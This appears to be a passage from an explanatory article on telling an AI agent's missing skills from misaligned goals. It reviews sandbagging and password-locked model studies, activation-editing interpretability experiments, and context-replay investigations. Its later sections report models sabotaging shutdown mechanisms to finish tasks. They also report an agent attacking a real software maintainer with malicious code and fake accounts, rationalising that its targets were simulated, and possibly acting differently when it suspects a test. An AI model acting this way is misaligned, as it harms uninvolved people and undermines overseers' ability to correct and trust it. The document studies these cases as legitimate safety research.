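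Learning from rewards was less reliable. In one method, the model went through 50 rounds of attempting 640 problems and then training on the 64 best answers. This recovered most of the performance in programming and critiques, but only if the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. On the mathematics problems, a model imitating the weakest language model rarely found a correct answer, so there was little to reward. Models imitating random text didn't recover at all.

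The lock may have been superficial because the researchers added it late in training, so they trained small networks on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden skills might be harder to bring out, because their models had been trained specifically to do each task well when given the password. The experiment shows that retraining usually finds a hidden skill. But it had no comparison model that lacked the skill, so it doesn't show how often retraining appears to find one that isn't there.

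A later study makes it less likely that the demonstrations had taught these skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes unlocking such models by changing their internal values without retraining them. This method worked about as well as fine-tuning across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On a separate set of locked models, it closed 99% of the gap for one but only 44% for another.

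### False alarms in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. Another team had to work out which models were hiding skills. When allowed to retrain the models, this team used one demonstration per task, written by a stronger model.

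Retraining on one demonstration restored the full performance of both locked models, though the team ran out of time to try it on the task where one of them, Oak, was underperforming. But retraining also raised an honest model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 percentage points, and the team wrongly concluded that the model was hiding its ability. Even with retraining, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

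The team trained each model on the same demonstration many times and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation. This made false alarms more likely, because the best of several noisy scores is usually higher than the starting score even if the training had no effect. Choosing the version on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

Some of the gains clearly came from what the demonstration contained. Scores at tic-tac-toe often rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstrated moves. The training raised Oak's score on a set of hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Either the training taught Oak something, or the password didn't bring out everything it could do.

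Transfer between tasks was no more conclusive. One locked model improved on many tasks after a demonstration of just one, while Oak improved on almost none. An honest model gained 10 points on reasoning problems whether the demonstration was of programming or reasoning. A demonstration of one task can therefore improve performance on others even in a model that isn't hiding anything, which weakens the argument from transfer in the password experiment.

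### Telling recovery from teaching

The type of training doesn't settle whether a skill is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model behaviors it wouldn't have produced by itself, while learning from rewards may only strengthen behaviors it already has.

With facts, retraining on material that doesn't contain them can show whether a model still had them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had unlearned facts about particular people or things recovered those facts after training on questions and answers in the same format about other people or things. The new material couldn't have taught the models those facts, so the models must have kept them.

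*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar recovery after training on unrelated material, and finds that this retraining mostly reversed the weight changes that had erased the concept.

This solution is harder to apply to a skill, because related practice may teach part of it. An agent that practices jumping onto empty ledges will get better at reaching coins on ledges, whether or not it could reach them before. The comparison agent should therefore get the same related practice.

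### When the skill doesn't come back

A failed attempt to recover a skill is weak evidence that the skill is missing. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed well below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. In the critique task, even the good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Demonstrations from a strong version of the same model worked much better.

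*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing retraining methods recovered more of a model's skill when combined with information about which parts of the network change when the model deliberately underperforms. On their own, those methods had evidently failed to recover some of the skill.

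Slow relearning can be misleading too. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained networks on an artificial language with four levels of rules, then on text that used only half the rules at each level. The networks soon stopped using the other half. The researchers then retrained one network on the full language from various stages of this second training and counted the steps until it used the missing rules again.

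The network relearned the rules at the three higher levels much faster than an untrained network learned them, even long after it had stopped using them. But it always took longer than the untrained network to learn the lowest-level rules, because it first had to undo the training against them. Someone who tested only those rules would have concluded that the network had lost them, even while its internal values still represented them. After much longer training on the restricted text, those representations decayed, and the network relearned only the top-level rules faster than an untrained network learned them.

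These relearning times come from a single run, but they show that relearning can be slow either because the skill is missing or because the agent has a strong tendency not to use it. An agent with a strong habit of running right might need many demonstrations before it stopped for a coin it had recognized all along.

### The CoinRun agent that turned back

The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained in 2023 until it went for the coin is a less controlled example, and an unusual one because it received no rewards in the changed levels. After the usual 200 million steps of original training, the retraining went as follows:

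1. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps.
2. The training method compared these images with images from the original levels and produced two possible reward functions, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin.
3. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the changed levels, scoring itself with the chosen function.

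The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the original. Besides turning back for coins, the retrained agent jumped straight to a coin near some monsters in one level, while the standard agent stayed stuck on the left. Another version pursued the average of the two reward functions instead of the one a person chose. It collected 65.42% of the coins, about halfway between the scores of the standard agent and the agent trained for the coin alone.

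Such a quick change suggests that the original training had already supplied most of the necessary skill. But Armstrong and colleagues didn't retrain a comparison agent. Since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the agent had at least 100 episodes of practice, which may have been enough to learn to turn left. The training method is also proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether the ability to recognize coins in the open came from the original policy or from the method.

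### Why the agent hadn't used the skill

If retraining brings out a behavior quickly, and the controls rule out that the retraining taught it, this supports the claim that the agent could already have produced the behavior. That holds at least under the Codex definition, which counts abilities that a little fine-tuning can bring out. The result doesn't show that the agent lacked the goal of producing the behavior.

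Donoway and colleagues give an example of a failure that doesn't come from a model's goals. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One demonstration can show it which kind of answer to give. The model could already add, but it lacked information about what the user wanted, which counts as a missing skill here. Its scores would rise just as steeply after the demonstration if it had had that information and given a different answer anyway.

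The same problem arises with the coin. An agent that goes right but has learned to recognize coins may need only a few demonstrations to start fetching them. An agent that seeks coins but recognizes them only against a wall may need equally few, because its goal is already to get coins and it only has to learn to recognize them without the wall. If both learn equally fast, the speed of learning doesn't favor either explanation.

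Testing the retrained agent doesn't reliably show what the original agent's goal was, because retraining may have changed the goal as well as the skill. An agent that now fetches coins may have acquired that goal from the demonstrations. The change may also be incomplete, as when Brown and Young's agents kept some of their old preferences through a second stage of training. The experimenter should therefore save the original weights and use them to test the agent's goal, for example by placing a copied wall behind the coin.

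## Editing internal activations alongside behavioral tests

An experimenter can avoid the side effects of retraining by changing some of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action, instead of its weights. Suppose a network keeps an internal record of where the cheese is. If the experimenter changes the recorded location and the mouse then navigates the maze to the new location, the record of the target is at least partly separate from the route-finding.

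### Reading a record and changing it

A probe can show that the network's activations encode the cheese's location, but not that this information affects what the mouse does. An *activation intervention* edits the activations while the network runs. If the mouse's behavior then changes as predicted, the network was probably using the edited activations.

What either kind of evidence says about goals and skills depends on what the agent did in the behavioral test.

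| What the agent does | Internal evidence | Explanation it favors | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a moved target | A probe reads the target's correct location | Goal, weakly | The network may not use that information |
| Ignores a moved target | A probe finds no trace of the target, or puts it in the wrong place | Skill, weakly | The probe may be at fault |
| Ignores a moved target | Writing the target's location into the record sends the agent there | Skill, because the agent acts on the record once it is right | The edit may be stronger than any real signal |
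| Ignores a moved target | The record is already right, and changing it makes no difference | Goal | Another copy of the record may guide the agent |
| Heads for the target but makes wrong moves | The wrong moves are right on a map decoded from the network | Skill | Some moves will fit a wrong map by chance |
| Reaches the target | Changing the record sends the agent competently elsewhere | Neither, since there is no failure to explain | The record may be only a visual cue |
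| Anything | The edit makes the agent act erratically | Neither | The edit has probably disrupted the network |

In CoinRun, for example, if the experimenter writes the location of a coin in the open into the agent's internal record, an agent that seeks coins but relies on a wall to find them should fetch the coin, while an agent that only aims to go right should still run past it.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

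In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives the maze as a 64-by-64-pixel color image. It had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode.

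Mini and colleagues first ran the mouse in new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It succeeded less often when the cheese was far from the corner or from the square where the routes split. Three such distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

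Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and that features of the maze determine which one prevails. But a mouse that wanted only cheese would behave much the same if it noticed cheese only from nearby and otherwise searched where cheese used to be. In their experiments, the straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, which suggests this second explanation. A mouse that knew where the cheese was would have no reason to care about the distance through walls.

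To look for a record of the cheese's location, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. The researchers compared the activations for different cheese positions and found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese.

Picking channels by eye invites mistakes, so they also tested whether these channels affected behavior:

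1. Run the network on a second maze and record the 11 channels.
2. Run it on the first maze, replacing its values in those channels with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the mouse's most likely move changes at the square where the routes part.

Across 200 mazes, the mouse's move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's move largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

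A broader check gave weaker results. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. By this measure, most of the effect of the cheese-tracking channels did not depend on the cheese's location. But the average includes many squares where moving the cheese wouldn't change the best move, so it probably understates the effect at squares where it would.

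### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then edited the activations that tracked the cheese's location. They changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting channel 55 to 5.5 at the position matching a chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In another version, they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0.

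To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, made each square the target in turn and calculated the *normalized path probability*:

P = [ π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t)

Here a₀ to aₜ₋₁ are the moves on the direct path of t steps from the start to the target, and s₀ to sₜ₋₁ are the squares where the mouse makes them. P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of these moves, which allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all 11 channels.

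These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse that made the right move with probability 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, and one with probability 0.647 would do so 1.3% of the time. The mouse could still arrive after some wasted moves, but the measure doesn't count those paths.

The edits made the mouse more likely to head for the chosen square, even when that square was far from the usual route to the corner, though they worked less well there. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track cheese. Some of the gap may instead arise because a single raised number poorly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

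The edits are good evidence that the target's location and the route-finding are partly separate. The experimenters supplied only a location, so the network must already have been able to find a route through the maze to a given place. An edit can also serve as a positive control. If the mouse ignores cheese on a square but goes there after an edit, it evidently could have reached the cheese.

### Whether the record is a goal or a sighting

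Overwriting the channels that record the cheese's location affects the mouse much as moving the cheese does. This shows that the mouse responds to cheese, but the channels may hold only a visual cue, and a cue can guide an agent whatever its goal is.

Another of Mini and colleagues' edits supports this reading. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese in a test of 100 mazes. Mini and colleagues think the subtraction mostly stops the network from perceiving cheese at one location, rather than removing its interest in cheese. In some mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the experimenters hid the cheese, although in at least one maze the two effects differed. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within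 about two squares of its original position, whereas a mouse that had lost interest in cheese should ignore it anywhere.

They made a similar vector for the top right corner. Adding it drew the mouse more strongly toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction, so the vector doesn't simply control how strongly the corner attracts the mouse.

Explaining the mouse's failures requires knowing whether the 11 channels respond to the cheese when the mouse ignores it. An experimenter could compare the channels' activations in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese and mazes where it runs to the corner instead. If the activations are equally strong in both, the mouse is probably detecting the cheese and pursuing something else. If they are faint when the mouse ignores the cheese, the experimenter could raise them to their usual strength and see whether the mouse goes to it.

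### Maps decoded from a language model

Many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves would have been correct if the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from its activations had been accurate. This favors a lack of skill over a different goal as the explanation for those moves. The maps were imprecise, and the probe often marked several neighboring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the goal's true location, even on 15-by-15 grids.

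However, Arghal and colleagues also made the reverse comparison. On 7-by-7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. On 15-by-15 grids, the share was 61.1%. Combined with the share of moves that were right on each map, these figures show which map the model followed when the two disagreed.

| Grid size | Moves right only on the real grid | Moves right only on the decoded map |
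|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

If the decoded map exactly matched the model's reading of the grid, the model should have followed that map in most of these cases. Instead, it usually followed the real grid when the grids were small, and followed the real grid and the decoded map about equally often when they were large. Probe errors could explain this, but a probe that makes so many errors is weak evidence that the model misread the grid.

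Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions only approximately. They counted a move as correct if it was right for any pair of agent and goal positions among the probe's three, five or ten most likely for each. More of the model's moves were correct by this measure than on the real grid. But if the list is long enough, almost any move is right for some pair. A comparison with randomly chosen nearby positions would show how much of the increase comes from allowing more positions.

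They also tried to change the model's record through *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. On 7-by-7 grids, they moved the agent or the goal so that every move that had been right became wrong. Then they copied activations between runs on the original and changed grids. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. The model's move never changed in 144 control runs where the right move was the same on both grids, so patching didn't simply disrupt the model.

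This is weaker than the result with the mouse. Copying every layer's activations for the text of a grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so it was likely to work whether or not the probe's map resembles anything the model uses. The skill explanation still looks better for this model, mainly because of the behavioral tests, with modest support from the decoded maps.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

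Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers built in no planning procedure. They trained two probes on the network's activations. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Probes trained on the puzzle itself did far worse, so the network had evidently computed something about its future moves.

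The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan in levels they built with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the first move of the long route until the agent made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level.

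| Edit | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Route of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. After these edits, the agent still reached its goal but did so differently, which suggests that its plan, too, is partly separate from its goal.

Decoded plans can also help distinguish a wrong goal from shortsightedness. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with one target at the entrance to a corridor, and another target and a box at the far end. A second box stood next to the entrance. Pushing this second box onto the nearby target permanently blocked the corridor, and the agent usually did this when the corridor was long. The agent could have had the proxy goal of getting any box onto any target quickly, especially since the usual Sokoban reward gives a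 point for each box placed.

The researchers held the agent still for a few steps at the start to give the network more time to compute. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. In the decoded plans, a route grew backward from the far end of the corridor until it reached the entrance, and the agent then planned to push the nearby box out of the way. An agent with the proxy goal would have no reason to do that even with extra time, so the failures seem to come from too little planning time.

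Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same design could solve long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were larger, even with extra time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified 59 channels that hold the network's plan and found that it failed on large levels because the plan faded as it grew longer. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 kept the plan from fading, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. This edit changed weights instead of activations, but it involved no training and no new rewards. The network had apparently been trying to solve the larger levels before the edit but lacked the skill.

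The network in the 2025 study seems to favor whichever plan connects to the target sooner or more strongly. That is normally the shortest one, so behavioral tests would have suggested a preference for short routes, as one would expect when the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished plans into its activations, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When both plans stopped two squares short of the target, the network took the longer route. When the longer plan stopped three squares short instead, it took the shorter route. This test used a single level, but a choice between two ordinary routes would not have revealed the difference.

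### When probes and edits mislead

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. The 2024 Sokoban study tested for this by using each probe both to read the activations and to edit them. The first column of numbers gives the probe's F1 score out of 100, which is lower when the probe misses things or reports things that aren't there.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the agent's action as intended |
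|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Someone who had only read the activations might have concluded that the network relies on all four kinds of information.

A failed edit also doesn't show that the network doesn't use the information. Even on the most generous measure, edits based on the probe for the agent's direction worked in only 20.7% of cases. The 2025 study edited the channels for the agent's movement directly in the same network and succeeded in 53.2%. The study suggests that the probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so edits based on them missed some of what matters.

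An edit can also push a network into a state that no real observation would produce. In the 2024 experiments, strong edits could make the agent act at random, while weak ones often failed to change its behavior. The experimenter should therefore check that the agent remains competent after an edit. Bush and colleagues did this by requiring it to finish the level. Activations recorded in real runs are safer than invented ones, though combining activations from two runs can still produce a state that never occurs naturally.

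In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent tended to resist edits that would have made it push a box somewhere the box could never leave. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent whose goal is to solve the puzzle would be expected to do this, but the agent may simply have returned to its old plan. The researchers had edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the rest of the network still held information that contradicted the edit. A better test would be to replace the plan on every square and then stop editing, because an agent that still returned to a good route would have had to work it out again.

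## Replaying a language-model agent's episode with facts changed

Outsiders can't edit the activations of most leading language models, because the companies that own the networks keep them private. But they can edit what the model reads. A language-model agent receives its instructions, its earlier reasoning and the results of its commands as one long text, called its *context*, and chooses its next step from that. An experimenter can copy the context from a real episode, change one fact in it and let the agent continue as though it had read the altered version all along:

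1. Choose a moment in the recorded episode shortly before the action that needs explaining.
2. Copy the context up to that moment and change one fact in the copy.
3. Resume the agent many times from each version, since a model can respond differently to the same text.
4. Use a simulator to answer the agent's commands, so that nothing it does reaches the outside world.
5. Compare how often the agent takes the action.

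If h is the original context and h′ the altered copy, the effect of the changed fact is

P(action | h′) − P(action | h)

The weights and the rest of the text are the same in both terms, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the edit. But the edit can have side effects, since the new sentence may contradict something else in the context or make the episode look staged.

### Misunderstanding as a third explanation

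An agent that works from text can misunderstand its instructions or its situation. Anthropic describes four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its model Claude. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. An agent that attacks a real computer in that position may be highly skilled and have no goal of harming anyone, because it may believe that the computer is part of the simulation.

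Knowledge counts as a skill here, so a misunderstanding is one form of the skill hypothesis. It deserves separate treatment because it makes a more specific prediction. Correcting the false belief should change the agent's behavior at once, without practice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal should carry on as before.

### Why some models resist shutdown

A dispute about shutdown shows how hard it can be to tell a misunderstanding from a goal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models by researchers at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. They found that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

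*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's setup, in which the model solved a list of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. Three of the most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

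The model might have had the goal of staying in operation, or of finishing the problems whatever anyone said about shutdown. Or it might have thought that its instructions put the problems first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations by changing what the model read. The team reran a similar episode from the start instead of resuming a recorded one, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

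| Version | Goal of staying in operation | Goal of finishing regardless | Thinks the problems come first | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes before the task is finished | Resists | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Same, with an instruction to allow shutdown | Resists | Resists | May resist | 84% |
| Same, and allowing shutdown takes priority | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
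| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate would be higher by Palisade's measure, because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even submitting the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the setup was a trick or a puzzle, in which case getting around the shutdown could have looked like the intended solution.

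Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions were less successful. According to Thorstad, telling the model in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the researchers added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, and in 2% when they said it came before every other instruction. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own setup and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's. Gemini complied in all 1,000 episodes with DeepMind's wording, so its true rate of resistance with that wording is very probably below 0.3%.

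Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, resistance reached 97% in the worst case. The instruction's position is relevant to Thorstad's objection that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, because the low figures for GPT-5 and o3 come from instructions in the user's message, where models were more obedient. Thorstad also objects that the study used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions about catastrophes from it.

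The compliance is harder to interpret, because telling a model that shutdown takes priority both gives it information and makes the demand stronger. A model might have understood the original instructions, resisted because it worked out that it couldn't finish if it shut down, and still given way to a stronger order. Critics of the DeepMind reading argue that this pattern is the worrying one, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A defender can reply that a goal the model adopts for one session, and drops when told to, is much less dangerous than one it brings to every session.

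The results count heavily against a strong goal of staying in operation, since Gemini complied even when it expected a newer model to replace it. They don't show whether Gemini misunderstood its instructions or had a goal of finishing the task that a firm enough order could override. To find out, the experimenter could keep the ambiguous instructions and ask the model which one takes priority. If it answers "shutdown" and then still resists, it hasn't misunderstood.

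### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used separate questions of this kind to investigate a more serious case. In July 2026, it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

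The agent had little chance of succeeding by legitimate means. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. The failure to find a permitted solution doesn't explain why the agent attacked a stranger, since it could have stopped. A misunderstanding might explain the attack, because Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI still wasn't sure how far the agent had believed this.

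In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run. The original context was too long to keep whole, so the testing software periodically had the model replace it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words in it, such as "personas", with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorized scope, that an attack would have consequences for real people, and that this route wouldn't lead to the protected data.

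The researchers used nine versions of the summary, containing 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, and resumed the task 25 times from each. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's commands for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the edited summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very probably above 88%. (The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing.) When they also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

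If the attack had come from a simple misunderstanding, it should have become rarer as the model's answers improved. The facts had no effect, but the explicit prohibition had a large one, much as a firm statement of priority did in the shutdown experiments. The model had already been told in one of the 16 clarifications that the maintainer was out of scope, so the prohibition may have worked mainly because it was more forceful.

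The researchers left further steps against the maintainer in the summary, listed under the model's plans, so the summary contradicted itself. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 followed the plan because it treated its earlier decisions as settled. Running the task with the same 16 clarifications but without those steps would show how much the plan contributed. This explanation is weaker for the three attacks that followed the prohibition, because few readers would take an old plan to override an explicit ban.

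### Knowing when asked and knowing while working

The direct questions are a control for knowledge, because the answers show that the model could conclude from the edited summary that a real person would suffer. But asking about something also draws attention to it. During the task, Mythos 5 might not have considered whether the maintainer was real, even if it could have worked this out.

| Explanation | Answer when asked | Attacks as the facts become clearer | Reasoning during the attack |
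|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the maintainer is part of the exercise | "Not a real person" | Become rarer | Treats the maintainer as fictional |
| Could work out the harm but doesn't consider it | "A real person" | Continue | Doesn't mention harm |
| Considers the harm and proceeds | "A real person" | Continue | Mentions harm, then goes ahead |

The models' written reasoning fits more than one of these explanations. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. In Järviniemi and colleagues' broader evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, 40% of Mythos 5's attacking runs did. In many runs, then, the model attacked without explicitly considering harm. When it did consider harm, it often decided that the people or the environment were simulated. Written reasoning may also leave out considerations that influence what a model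 does.

The control's result depends on how the experimenter words the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked when they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behavior clearly differed in just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm to a real person may itself imply that the person is real. In another version, the researchers told the models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded the opposite.

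A model's answer can also become outdated as an episode continues. In 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often its answers stated that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. Little of the evidence it had found supported this change. Another model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's commands and rated them as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for one in one run, and neither in the other six.

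Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion allows it to continue. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such files are common in projects run by people. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so the cause is unlikely to be a general lack of reasoning ability.

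If this is right, the misunderstanding and the goal are compatible explanations. The model may sincerely believe the maintainer is fictional, but hold that belief because its goal is to finish the task. Correcting the belief wouldn't help for long, since the model would soon find another reason to believe the same thing.

However, the one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good arguments available and less need for bad ones. A model that tends to suspect simulations everywhere would also make one-sided errors, whatever its goals. The researchers could test this with a puzzle that the model can solve only if a certain person is real. A model with motivated reasoning should then find reasons to believe that the person is real, while a model that suspects simulations everywhere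 should remain doubtful.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed the same run but changed a different part of the context. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures. In replays from early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time. The rate was 5% when the edited transcript showed it was dealing with real developers.

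The two investigations' results are more consistent than they first appear. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had taken its first steps against the maintainer, so they are best compared with Anthropic's later replays. If the true chance of stopping was 5%, a set of 25 runs would contain no stops about 28% of the time, so AISI's result is unsurprising if Anthropic's figure is right.

The drop from 83% to 13% suggests that Mythos 5 often failed to consider a harm it could have recognized. Once the thought was in its reasoning, it usually held back. However, a worry written into the model's own reasoning both gives it information and makes it appear to have been concerned about harm already, so part of the drop could come from the model staying consistent with that concern. Putting the same sentence in a command's output would help separate the two effects, because there it would be only information.

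Anthropic suggests that the later replays show a kind of "momentum". This could mean that Mythos 5 becomes more committed to a plan as it carries it out, or that it tends to continue any pattern in the text. An experimenter could rewrite the record so that a different agent took the earlier steps and Mythos 5 is taking over. If Mythos 5 then stops much more often, commitment to its own plan probably caused the momentum.

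### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

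A low attack rate can also result from a lack of opportunity or skill, as with the small models in the virtual desktop tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

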